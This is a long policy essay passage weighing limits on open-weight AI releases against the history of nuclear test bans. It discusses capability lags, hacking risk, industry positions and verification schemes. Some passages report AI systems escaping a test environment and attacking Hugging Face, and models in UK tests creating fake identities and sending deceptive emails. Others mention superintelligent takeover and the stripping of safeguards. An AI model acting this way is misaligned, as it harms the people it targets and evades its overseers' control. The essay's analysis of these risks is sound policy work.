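| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

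AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. Measurements differ on whether open models are furthest behind in hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about level with a December 2025 model overall but with a February 2026 model in hacking, so its lag was shorter in hacking.

The true lag may be somewhat longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Interconnects warns that averages can hide a dramatic difference on a single test.

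### What a delay is worth

Open-weight models already lag behind the best closed models without a ban, and a ban would add to that lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study that measured models' hacking ability by how long the same tasks would take a person. The length of task that the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, and open models trailed by about that long. So when an open-weight model is released, defenders with access to the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as it can. With another six months of delay, they could handle tasks about four times as long.

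Better tools for finding weaknesses help only if people use them to make repairs. If defenders start repairing weaknesses as soon as a closed model finds them, and an open-weight model of similar ability arrives six months later, they have six months to work. A ban that held for another six months would give them a year. The repair rates in this table are invented.

| System | Time to fix half of what remains | Still exposed after 6 months | After 12 months |
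|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 2 weeks | Almost none | Almost none |
| Hospital network | 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| Industrial controls | 3 years | 89% | 79% |

The extra six months help the hospital most, because browser users would have updated anyway and most owners of industrial controls would still be exposed after a year. A delay is therefore most useful when it is about as long as the repairs take. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Browser users could update within two weeks, but a hospital would need longer to make its repairs.

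Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Finding and fixing flaws can therefore create new openings for attackers if the fixes reach users slowly.

Supporters and critics of open models disagree about who makes better use of the time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since a good defence can spread quickly among companies with security staff and hardly at all among those without.

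A ban would also take cheap tools away from defenders. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far. A small organisation might be able to afford regular checks of its own network at the lower prices but not at the highest.

### When delay does not help

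Some threats take longer to prepare for than any ban is likely to last. If vaccines and DNA screening need five years to improve, a six-month delay spares people six months of risk but leaves them facing much the same danger afterwards.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that campaigners should save their political effort for dangers where the first disaster would come too late for governments to respond, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win. The blog's author argues that governments rarely act before a disaster but react strongly after a first small one. The author also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give people time to prepare if the closed models are under control. The post therefore treats hacking as a danger that can wait, along with biological attacks, because AI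 would make a biological attack twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times as deadly. The author admits that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no smaller attack before a far deadlier one becomes possible.

That exception seems more serious than the post suggests, because a ban passed after a first attack would stop new releases but leave existing models in circulation. If lawmakers took a year to respond and the recent rate of progress continued, open models could by then handle hacking tasks more than four times as long. For biological weapons, the models published by then might be enough.

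Another risk is that a long-lasting ban could end with a sudden jump in what criminals can do. If the ban held for two and a half years while closed models kept improving at the same rate, the first model to get out could handle hacking tasks nearly 40 times as long as those the last legally released model could handle. Defenders would have had closed models to practise with, but they would not have seen what criminals do with models of intermediate capability. Raising the limit as defences improve would make the jump smaller, though it would also put more capable models in criminals' hands sooner.

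## Do AI developers have the reasons for restraint that states had?

Only some developers do. The companies with the best models mostly keep their weights private, chiefly because they sell access to the models, while developers a few months behind have good commercial reasons to publish. Neither Washington nor Beijing is pressing them to stop. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but in 2026 the United States and China are competing to supply the world with open models. The remaining source of pressure for restraint is public alarm after a visible disaster, which may come too late.

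### Hosting as a substitute

Governments found it easier to give up atmospheric tests because they could still test underground, and easier to give up underground tests once stockpile stewardship could maintain old warheads. Similarly, an AI developer that doesn't publish its weights can still offer the model by hosting it. This substitute suits some companies better than underground testing suited governments, because underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones, while hosting is how OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money. Those two companies would probably keep most of their weights private even if publishing them were perfectly safe.

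Other companies gain when models are free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that publishing the Llama models didn't undercut Meta's revenue because its business was not selling access to models.

In July 2026 a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Fortune (2026) reported about 25 signatories on the first day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by early August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position, and the signatures mostly fit this pattern.

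| Main business | Effect of free models on it | Examples | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to leading models | Push its prices down | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI did, Anthropic did not |
| Selling chips | Increase demand | Nvidia, AMD | Yes |
| Renting out computing power | Increase demand | Microsoft, Amazon | Yes |
| Products that use AI | Lower its costs | DoorDash, Uber | Yes |
| Developing models that trail the leaders | Win users, if the models are its own | Mistral, Reflection | Yes |

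OpenAI stands out among the signatories because, only days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as opposing open models. But OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter contains no request for anyone to publish anything.

Hosting also doesn't suit some users. Banks, retailers and software companies like open-weight models because they can control the cost, the model's behaviour and where their data goes, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). A company that runs a power grid may not want to send details of its systems to an outside provider.

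Customers who depend on an AI provider also depend on that provider's government. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The models came back in July, but until then customers who had built their systems on them had to manage without them. Customers can depend on an open model because no government can switch off a copy they have already downloaded, but for the same reason a dangerous open model can't be recalled.

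A developer can meet some of these needs by giving a large customer a private copy of the weights under contract. It is unlikely to do this for a school, though, and private copies can leak, as Mistral's did in 2024.

### The case for openness

The letter's signatories argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training their own, and can save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. These users can also keep their data and any improvements they make. The signatories say competition then spreads from developers to the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications, lowering prices further.

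On safety, the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that could go undetected outside the company if the model were closed. They also think it risky for a whole economy to rely on a handful of closed models, since each would be a single point of failure.

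Events that summer strengthened this part of the case. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, which later counted 17,600 hacking actions by two of them between 9 and 13 July. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found two closed models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Although the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that a model stays under control.

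Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told the UN Security Council in September that the bigger risk was a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His team had needed a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in because closed American ones refused to help. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that open weights can last but thinks they could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

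The comparison with nuclear testing is weakest in who would lose from a ban. The test bans restricted weapons laboratories and armed forces, while most other people lost nothing and were exposed to less fallout. A ban on weight releases would deprive schools, small companies and poorer countries of something useful, though they have done no harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted much of the letter's case in a statement that Anthropic published days later. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. He disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but producing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well.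 He wanted each model tested before release to settle the question.

The two sides disagree less than they appeared to. The signatories draw their evidence from software and computer security, where openness has a good record, and don't discuss biology. Their argument is convincing for the great majority of models but offers little guidance on a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Leaders and followers

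The United States lost little by stopping nuclear tests in 1992 because it already had data from more than a thousand of them. The leading AI companies also lose little by withholding weights. But the American moratorium helped preserve the country's lead because other countries also had reason to stop, whereas Moonshot has no less reason to publish its weights if Anthropic withholds its own.

Being behind often leads AI developers to publish their models. A company with the second-best hosted model has to persuade customers to choose it over a better-known rival, whereas a free download attracts users who would never have bought access. In the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese models, written with the House's select committee on China, two Republican chairs say American businesses are adopting the models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as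 the leading American ones. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using them for work such as customer support, coding and taking inventory.

The chairs see a deliberate Chinese strategy. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a plan to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for users to leave. Chinese developers can afford to run at a loss because they receive state investment and subsidised computing.

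The chairs are hostile to the models, which they compare to the Huawei telecoms equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to remove, and they want Congress to act again, so their account should be read with that in mind. A national strategy also isn't necessary to explain the releases, since Mistral publishes weights without any help from Beijing. State money still matters because a company with patient backers can keep giving models away for longer than its sales would allow, so waiting for the money to run out would be a poor plan.

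Companies may also publish their weights only for a time. The chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best American models, but did not release the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). Alibaba sells cloud computing and had kept earlier "Max" models private too, so the most likely explanation is that it wants customers to pay for its best models.

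If other Chinese developers did the same, more of the strongest models would stay private without any agreement. But this restraint would be fragile. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, and whichever company trails next year will have the same reason to release its weights.

### Safety or sales?

Companies that withhold weights tend to cite safety, while their critics point to commercial motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. The Next Web points out that Anthropic has a particular grievance, because the White House accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3.

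Amodei denies wanting a ban. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker ones exempt. Anthropic would have to take these tests too, but it could do so more easily than a small developer, so we can't tell from the proposal alone which motive is stronger.

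Cases where safety and profit favor different choices are more useful to examine. Publishing a retired model that is weaker than the open models already available would add almost no danger. The leading closed companies rarely do this, which suggests that they keep much of their work private to protect trade secrets and sales.

Other decisions are hard to explain by profit. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release in the spring of 2026 because it was too good at hacking, although it could have charged for access. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking than it could have been. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. These companies did give something up, though they may also have been thinking of their reputations.

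This gained them little time. The House chairs report that within five months of the decision on Mythos Preview, an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Similarly, in February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model that August, and OpenAI published the original in November.

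Concern for reputation is a weak reason for restraint in the AI industry. Software developers regard publishing as respectable and expect an explanation from a company that refuses. Governments accused of nuclear testing deny it. In July 2026, by contrast, Amodei defended Anthropic against the charge of favoring restraint, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

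### What Washington and Beijing want

An executive order of June 2026 told US officials to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days. Officials showed the framework to a group of companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and it explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The review therefore leaves out open models, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw once they are released.

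Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so reviewing those safeguards would mean little, and the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The second reason is close to official policy. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth".

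In *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the independent researcher Burak Oktenli defends the exclusion. He argues that people will modify an open model within days, so a federal test would soon be out of date but would still make the model look officially approved. He would rather encourage developers to publish repeatable evaluations, and test finished systems in which a model has access to passwords, networks and tools.

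Oktenli is right that passing a test could mislead people, but his argument also supports testing before release. An open model's developer can't correct a mistake after release the way a closed model's developer can. Testers could also train a private copy for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to learn roughly what others could turn the model into. Testing finished systems makes sense for a bank's software, but it would miss systems built by criminals, who won't submit them.

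The administration has wavered over the exclusion. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. On 13 August PYMNTS relayed a *WIRED* report that officials were preparing to include open models that reached frontier level. Two months later the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the uncertainties. In November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still keeping the framework secret. The August exclusion is therefore the last known position.

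American open-weight developers don't all welcome being left out. Nolan found that some expected to catch up faster with fewer obstacles, while others feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, many had no way to find out more because the White House had excluded most open-source developers from the preview.

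Congress has mostly responded to Chinese releases by calling for American ones. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Chinese releases are giving American policymakers a reason to promote US models, much as a foreign nuclear test gives a government a reason to test.

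China has its own reasons to keep models open. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries without nuclear weapons raised similar objections to nuclear rules for decades, but they got a promise of disarmament in exchange for restraint. A government that gave up access to open models would also want something in return.

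The United States and China have reached one agreement on open models, and it supports them. On 23 July 2026, the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), including both countries, signed a statement in Chengdu backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance". In The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), the analyst Wei Sun says the phrase gives hesitant governments a way to test and verify open models before using them. That could be a start, but the reported text contains no standard for secure models or promise to withhold insecure ones.

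The 1963 test ban was easier to agree on than a limit on open-weight releases would be, because both superpowers already had the bomb and neither wanted other countries to get it. The United States and China each worry that other countries will come to depend on its rival's models, and a joint limit would stop both from countering this by releasing their own. Their interests may overlap more on models that could help someone make biological weapons, which would threaten both populations regardless of who released the model.

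### What would play the part of fallout?

Fallout helped end atmospheric testing because it reached people far from any test site and scientists could measure it in milk and teeth and trace its source. Harm from open-weight models is often harder to trace. A criminal who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with the developer, and the victim of a hack may never learn whether AI was involved.

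Sometimes the public can connect an attack to a particular open-weight model. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House chairs, the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is close to an AI equivalent of fallout, because the attack hit ordinary people's banks and was linked to a named model. The chairs treat it as a warning but still recommend more American-made open models.

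In the summer's best-known AI incident, closed models attacked Hugging Face and an open model helped to investigate, so Delangue could cite it in favour of openness. A disaster will turn people against weight releases only if they can see that it would not have happened without one.

In an August 2026 post, Alexander argued for waiting anyway. He advised campaigners to push for early action only where it would be too late to respond after the first disaster. He thinks the supporters of open weights are too numerous and too sure of themselves for a ban to pass now, so campaigning for one would fail and use up goodwill. He expects criminal hacking to cost billions of dollars and then lead to a ban, because people demand drastic measures after a disaster, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

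Biological attacks are the hard case for him, because AI may improve too fast for a small attack to come first as a warning. He takes some comfort from history. Among the bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median number of deaths is zero, and many of the traditional agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up well. He also thinks AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would already have alarmed people by then.

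He is probably right about the politics. A general ban has little chance in Washington, with 235 signatories on one side and no organised campaign for a ban on the other, and the South Korean attacks have not changed that. His reassurance about biology is less convincing. The median attack is a poor measure of the danger, because one successful release of a contagious virus could kill more people than all the failed attacks combined. Alarm about hacking might not help with biology either, since lawmakers tend to regulate what frightened them.

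The history of fallout also suggests that restraint may come slowly. The treaty came nine years after Castle Bravo and dealt only with the visible part of the problem, while governments carried on testing underground. A government embarrassed by AI-assisted hacking could similarly ban Chinese models from federal offices, which would show voters a response without stopping criminals from downloading the same weights.

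## What would an agreement on weight releases borrow from the test bans?

An agreement on weight releases could copy much from the test bans. It could forbid an act that everyone can see, let developers keep their private models, and start with matching promises instead of a treaty. Compliance would have to be checked differently, because seismometers detect a nuclear test only after it has happened, and that would be too late for a dangerous release. Someone would have to examine the model beforehand, which requires the developer's cooperation. The agreement would therefore be least effective against uncooperative developers, who are the ones it most needs to restrain.

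### Ban an act that others can see

The test bans prohibited nuclear test explosions but did not restrict warheads, laboratories or simulations. A similar agreement on weight releases would let developers train any model and sell access to it, but would bar them from publishing the weights of certain models.

Governments have used this design more recently in space. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a ground-launched missile. The collision left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind and invited other countries to do the same. The pledge covers only destructive tests, so a state may still build such a missile, keep it and fire it at an empty point in space. This limit makes the pledge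 easy to check, because radars can track the debris and nobody has to inspect a missile.

More than thirty countries had pledged by the end of 2023 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and the UN General Assembly had backed the pledge in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. But of the four countries that had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile (the United States, Russia, China and India), only the United States joined. India abstained on the UN resolution. Russia and China voted against it, objecting that the pledge let the United States keep the missiles it already had, and they wanted a treaty against weapons in space instead. Their complaint has some merit. The United States had shot down one of its own satellites in 2008 and had little need to test again, much as with nuclear weapons.

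A pledge on weights would probably attract the same kind of support. Companies that sell access to their models could sign immediately, as could dozens that have never trained a leading model. The important signatures would be those of Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the few others that publish strong models.

The space pledge also has a clear line, because a satellite has either been destroyed or it hasn't. The CTBT sets its line at zero yield. Hardly anyone proposes to ban all weight releases, and every capable model can help a hacker a little, so a release agreement would have to set a limit on a continuous scale of capability. Outsiders would see that a model had been published, but not where it fell on that scale. Kimi K3's hacking results depended heavily on which test was used, so the parties would have to name the tests in advance. Otherwise they would end up arguing about measurements,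 as the superpowers did over the 150-kiloton limit.

### Peaceful explosions and helpful models

Some people have good reasons to do what a ban forbids. From the late 1950s, American engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to free natural gas trapped in rock, and they set off 27 in a programme called Plowshare. The Soviet Union set off about 120 for similar purposes. In 1966 it used one to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for almost three years.

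A nuclear explosive that can dig a canal can also be used as a weapon. India called its first nuclear test, at Pokhran in May 1974, a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, told an Indian news agency that "the Pokhran test was a bomb".

The superpowers were negotiating over the same problem at the time. Their 1974 treaty limited weapon tests to 150 kilotons but left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement, which they signed in 1976. Since nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test by its effects, the second treaty applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. It allowed a group of explosions to total as much as 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could send observers to measure each one. By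 the time the treaty entered into force in December 1990, both countries had given up peaceful explosions.

China revived the issue of peaceful explosions during the CTBT negotiations and held out for an exemption until June 1996. Under the compromise, any member may ask a review conference, to be held ten years after the treaty enters into force, to consider allowing them. The conference can recommend this only by consensus, which gives every other member a veto, and the treaty would then need an amendment that rules out any military benefit. The compromise let China say that it had kept the question open.

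An exemption for releases that help research or defence would have the same weakness as one for peaceful explosions. A hospital could use the released weights to check its network, but a gang could use them to attack it, and the developer cannot choose who downloads them. A release's stated purpose would therefore be worthless as a test for the exemption, and almost any developer could honestly state a good one.

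An agreement on weight releases could borrow a better idea from Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised that countries without nuclear weapons could have peaceful nuclear explosions carried out for them at low cost, while a nuclear-weapon state kept the device. No country ever used the offer, but a hosted model works on the same principle, since people can use the model while the host keeps the weights.

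The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, applies a similar principle in *Beyond the Binary*. Under its scheme, most models would stay open to everyone, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, as with medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could run experiments in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could use a model without holding its weights. The centre accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

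The tier for vetted researchers is the weak point. Meta tried roughly this with LLaMA in 2023, and somebody leaked the weights in about a week. Biobanks face the same risk, but a stolen medical record is far less useful to a criminal than a stolen hacking model. For the most dangerous models, the sandbox is probably the only tier that would work as a safeguard.

Peaceful explosions were also easy to give up because customers didn't want the radioactive gas they released, and ordinary methods of digging were cheaper. Many people already use open models for useful work, so an agreement that blocked them until every member agreed otherwise would sacrifice far more benefit than the CTBT's clause did. It would be fairer to let developers publish by default and require proof of safety only above a stated level.

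### Begin with parallel promises

The PTBT needed only three ratifications, from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and it entered into force nine weeks after they signed it. More than a hundred other countries joined at their own pace. The CTBT requires ratification by 44 listed states, so any one of them can block it, and it has still not entered into force after thirty years. An agreement on weight releases should follow the PTBT and take effect between the countries that have joined.

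An agreement on weight releases could begin with matching promises by individual developers or governments instead of a treaty. The test moratoria of the early 1990s began as separate national decisions, each of which made the next one easier. The test moratorium promises of 1958 kept expiring, so each renewal was an occasion to leave. An open-ended promise with three months' notice of withdrawal, as in the PTBT, would avoid those renewals and at least give defenders a warning before the next release.

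The 1958 promises were also conditional on what others did. If every developer's promise lapsed as soon as anyone published a banned model, one release would end the whole arrangement. A narrower condition would work better. After an outsider published a model, members could publish models no more capable than that one, because withholding an equally capable model would protect hardly anyone.

This condition could still let the limit rise gradually, since a developer will tend to judge its own model no more dangerous than its rival's. An outside tester would have to train copies of both models for harmful tasks and compare them.

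### What a developer would have to show

The sensors that detect nuclear tests have no equivalent for unreleased models, which sit on private machines and give off no signal that reveals their capabilities. A developer would therefore have to provide evidence of what a model can do before publishing one near the agreed limit.

| What the developer shows | How it could show it | What could still go wrong |
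|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announces the model and the planned date several weeks ahead | A few weeks may be too short for thorough tests |
| Test results | Gives testers a private copy, which they also train for harmful tasks | Better software around the model may bring out abilities the tests missed |
| That testers saw the right model | Publishes a digital fingerprint of the tested file | The developer can publish a different file, though others will notice |
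| Custody of the weights | Lists who holds copies and keeps access records | The records omit any copy that someone made secretly |

The fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the string, so anyone who downloads the model can check whether it is the one that passed. Of the four items, only this one works like a seismometer, in that outsiders can check it from anywhere without permission, but only after the release.

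Custody matters because a developer could get around an agreement that covers only public releases by giving private copies to hundreds of "partners". It also matters because if a model fails and can't be released, the developer has to keep the weights secure for years. It may never have built the security to do that because it planned to publish them.

*Beyond the Binary* suggests presenting the test results as a safety case, a format that the UK's AI Security Institute has been developing. The developer makes precise claims, for example that the model cannot help a novice make a particular pathogen, and gives the evidence and reasoning for each. Reviewers can then challenge a specific claim instead of a general assurance.

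Some of this exists in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and applies to open and closed models. Because developers cannot monitor an open model after release, the code stresses safeguards and documentation before release. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code, so at least one important open-weight developer has accepted the principle of pre-release checks.

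### What inspectors would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) how the need to check compliance can prevent an agreement. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure a state is keeping its promise, but what they see may also help the other side attack or outcompete that state. If the access needed to catch cheating exceeds what a state can safely give, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in the superpowers' Cold War rivalry, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War.

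The test bans mostly avoided the conflict between verification and secrecy. A seismic station in Norway can record a Russian nuclear explosion without anyone entering Russia, and the recording gives a rough yield but reveals almost nothing about the warhead's design. The exception was the dispute over on-site inspections, which helped prevent a comprehensive ban in 1963.

An unreleased model is a harder case, because a tester who wants to train it for harmful tasks needs the weights, which are the whole product. Neither American nor Chinese officials would want an institute in the other country to hold a copy of their own country's unreleased model.

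The developer's plan to give everyone the weights makes this conflict milder. If the model passes, the tester has only received it a few weeks early. That gives a government some advantage, since it could use the model in that time to find flaws in software that the developer's country relies on. The main danger is when the model fails, because the tester then has a model too dangerous to publish and a report on exactly what makes it dangerous.

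A limit on releases also doesn't require anyone to prove that no secret model exists, because a model kept secret hasn't been released. Inspectors would need access to one model at a time, at the developer's request. A ban on training would require them to do far more, including searching for hidden data centres.

The simplest way to protect secrets is for each country to test its own developers' models using methods that all members have agreed on. A government might wrongly pass a model that its own industry wants to publish, but anyone could repeat the tests on the published weights, so a false result would soon come out. That would be too late to stop the release, but it would damage the government's credibility the next time.

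Baker's history of nuclear verification gives some reason for patience. The strongest systems for checking compliance with each type of nuclear treaty have had no known major failures, and all of them grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors of civil nuclear sites started with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Some early systems failed badly. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, and governments strengthened the rules as a result.

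That way of learning is a poor fit for weights. Inspectors discovered the Iraqi programme before it produced a bomb, but a model released after a weak check stays public permanently. A release agreement could still start with weak checks if it started early, with models whose release would do limited harm. Developers and testers would then have made most of their mistakes before they had to test models whose release could do serious harm.

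### Would it be better to limit training?

Some people think an agreement on releases would regulate the wrong step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Its limits apply to training and are set by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. The notes cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for a numerical limit.

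| Operations used in training a new model | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing beforehand |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is slightly below what developers used for leading open-weight models in 2025. Inspectors would work inside the training facility, see the code and data under supervision, and take no storage devices out. Scher and colleagues admit their plan still risks leaking sensitive information.

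They prefer to stop training because they fear a system that escapes its developer's control, which could do harm even if nobody published its weights. A release agreement would not prevent that harm. They also estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that only a giant company can train today would need less than a twenty-fifth of the computation in three years, so more developers could break a release ban.

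Both points are sound, but the draft has its own gap on weights. According to its notes, nobody can stop people from using models that developers have already released. The draft would instead ban large modifications, limiting further training of older models to 10²³ operations. Removing safeguards takes much less than that. By the usual rule of thumb, training uses about six operations per parameter for each token. Kyle O'Brien's team tried to restore the missing biological knowledge of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with 300 million tokens, which comes to roughly 10¹⁹ operations. The same amount of text would take at most 5 × 10²¹ operations on a model the size of Kimi K3. Even that is below the draft's threshold for reporting a training run.

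A limit on releases also has the technical advantage that people can test the model, which already exists by the time a developer is ready to publish it. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather set training limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they count operations as a substitute. The two limits deal with different dangers, and a government worried about both misuse and loss of control would want both. A release limit is much less demanding, so it is more likely to happen first.

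### Objections from supporters of open weights

Many supporters of open models see a required check before release as a form of licensing, and they can reasonably ask who could refuse the licence. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China may withhold approval of a training run. A similar rule for releases would let Washington block a Moonshot model because American companies were losing customers to it, and Beijing could do the same to a Meta model. Setting the tests and the pass mark in advance would make this harder, though the two governments would then fight over the pass mark.

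The burden would also fall unevenly. A large company can afford weeks of outside testing, but a university or a startup may not be able to. Developers in poorer countries would have to wait for approval from institutes in richer ones. Setting the limit high would exempt nearly all of these developers, because very few of them can train a model close to the frontier.

The hardest objection to answer is the lack of evidence. *Beyond the Binary* conceded in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. The attacks on South Korean banks in 2026 were serious but far from catastrophic. Supporters of a limit are asking developers to accept a definite loss now to protect against a harm that may never come. That is easier to justify for biological weapons than for most hacking. An agreement that covered only biology would lose fewer potential members.

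### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's shorter statement confirmed both steps and a meeting in November. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, immediately warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

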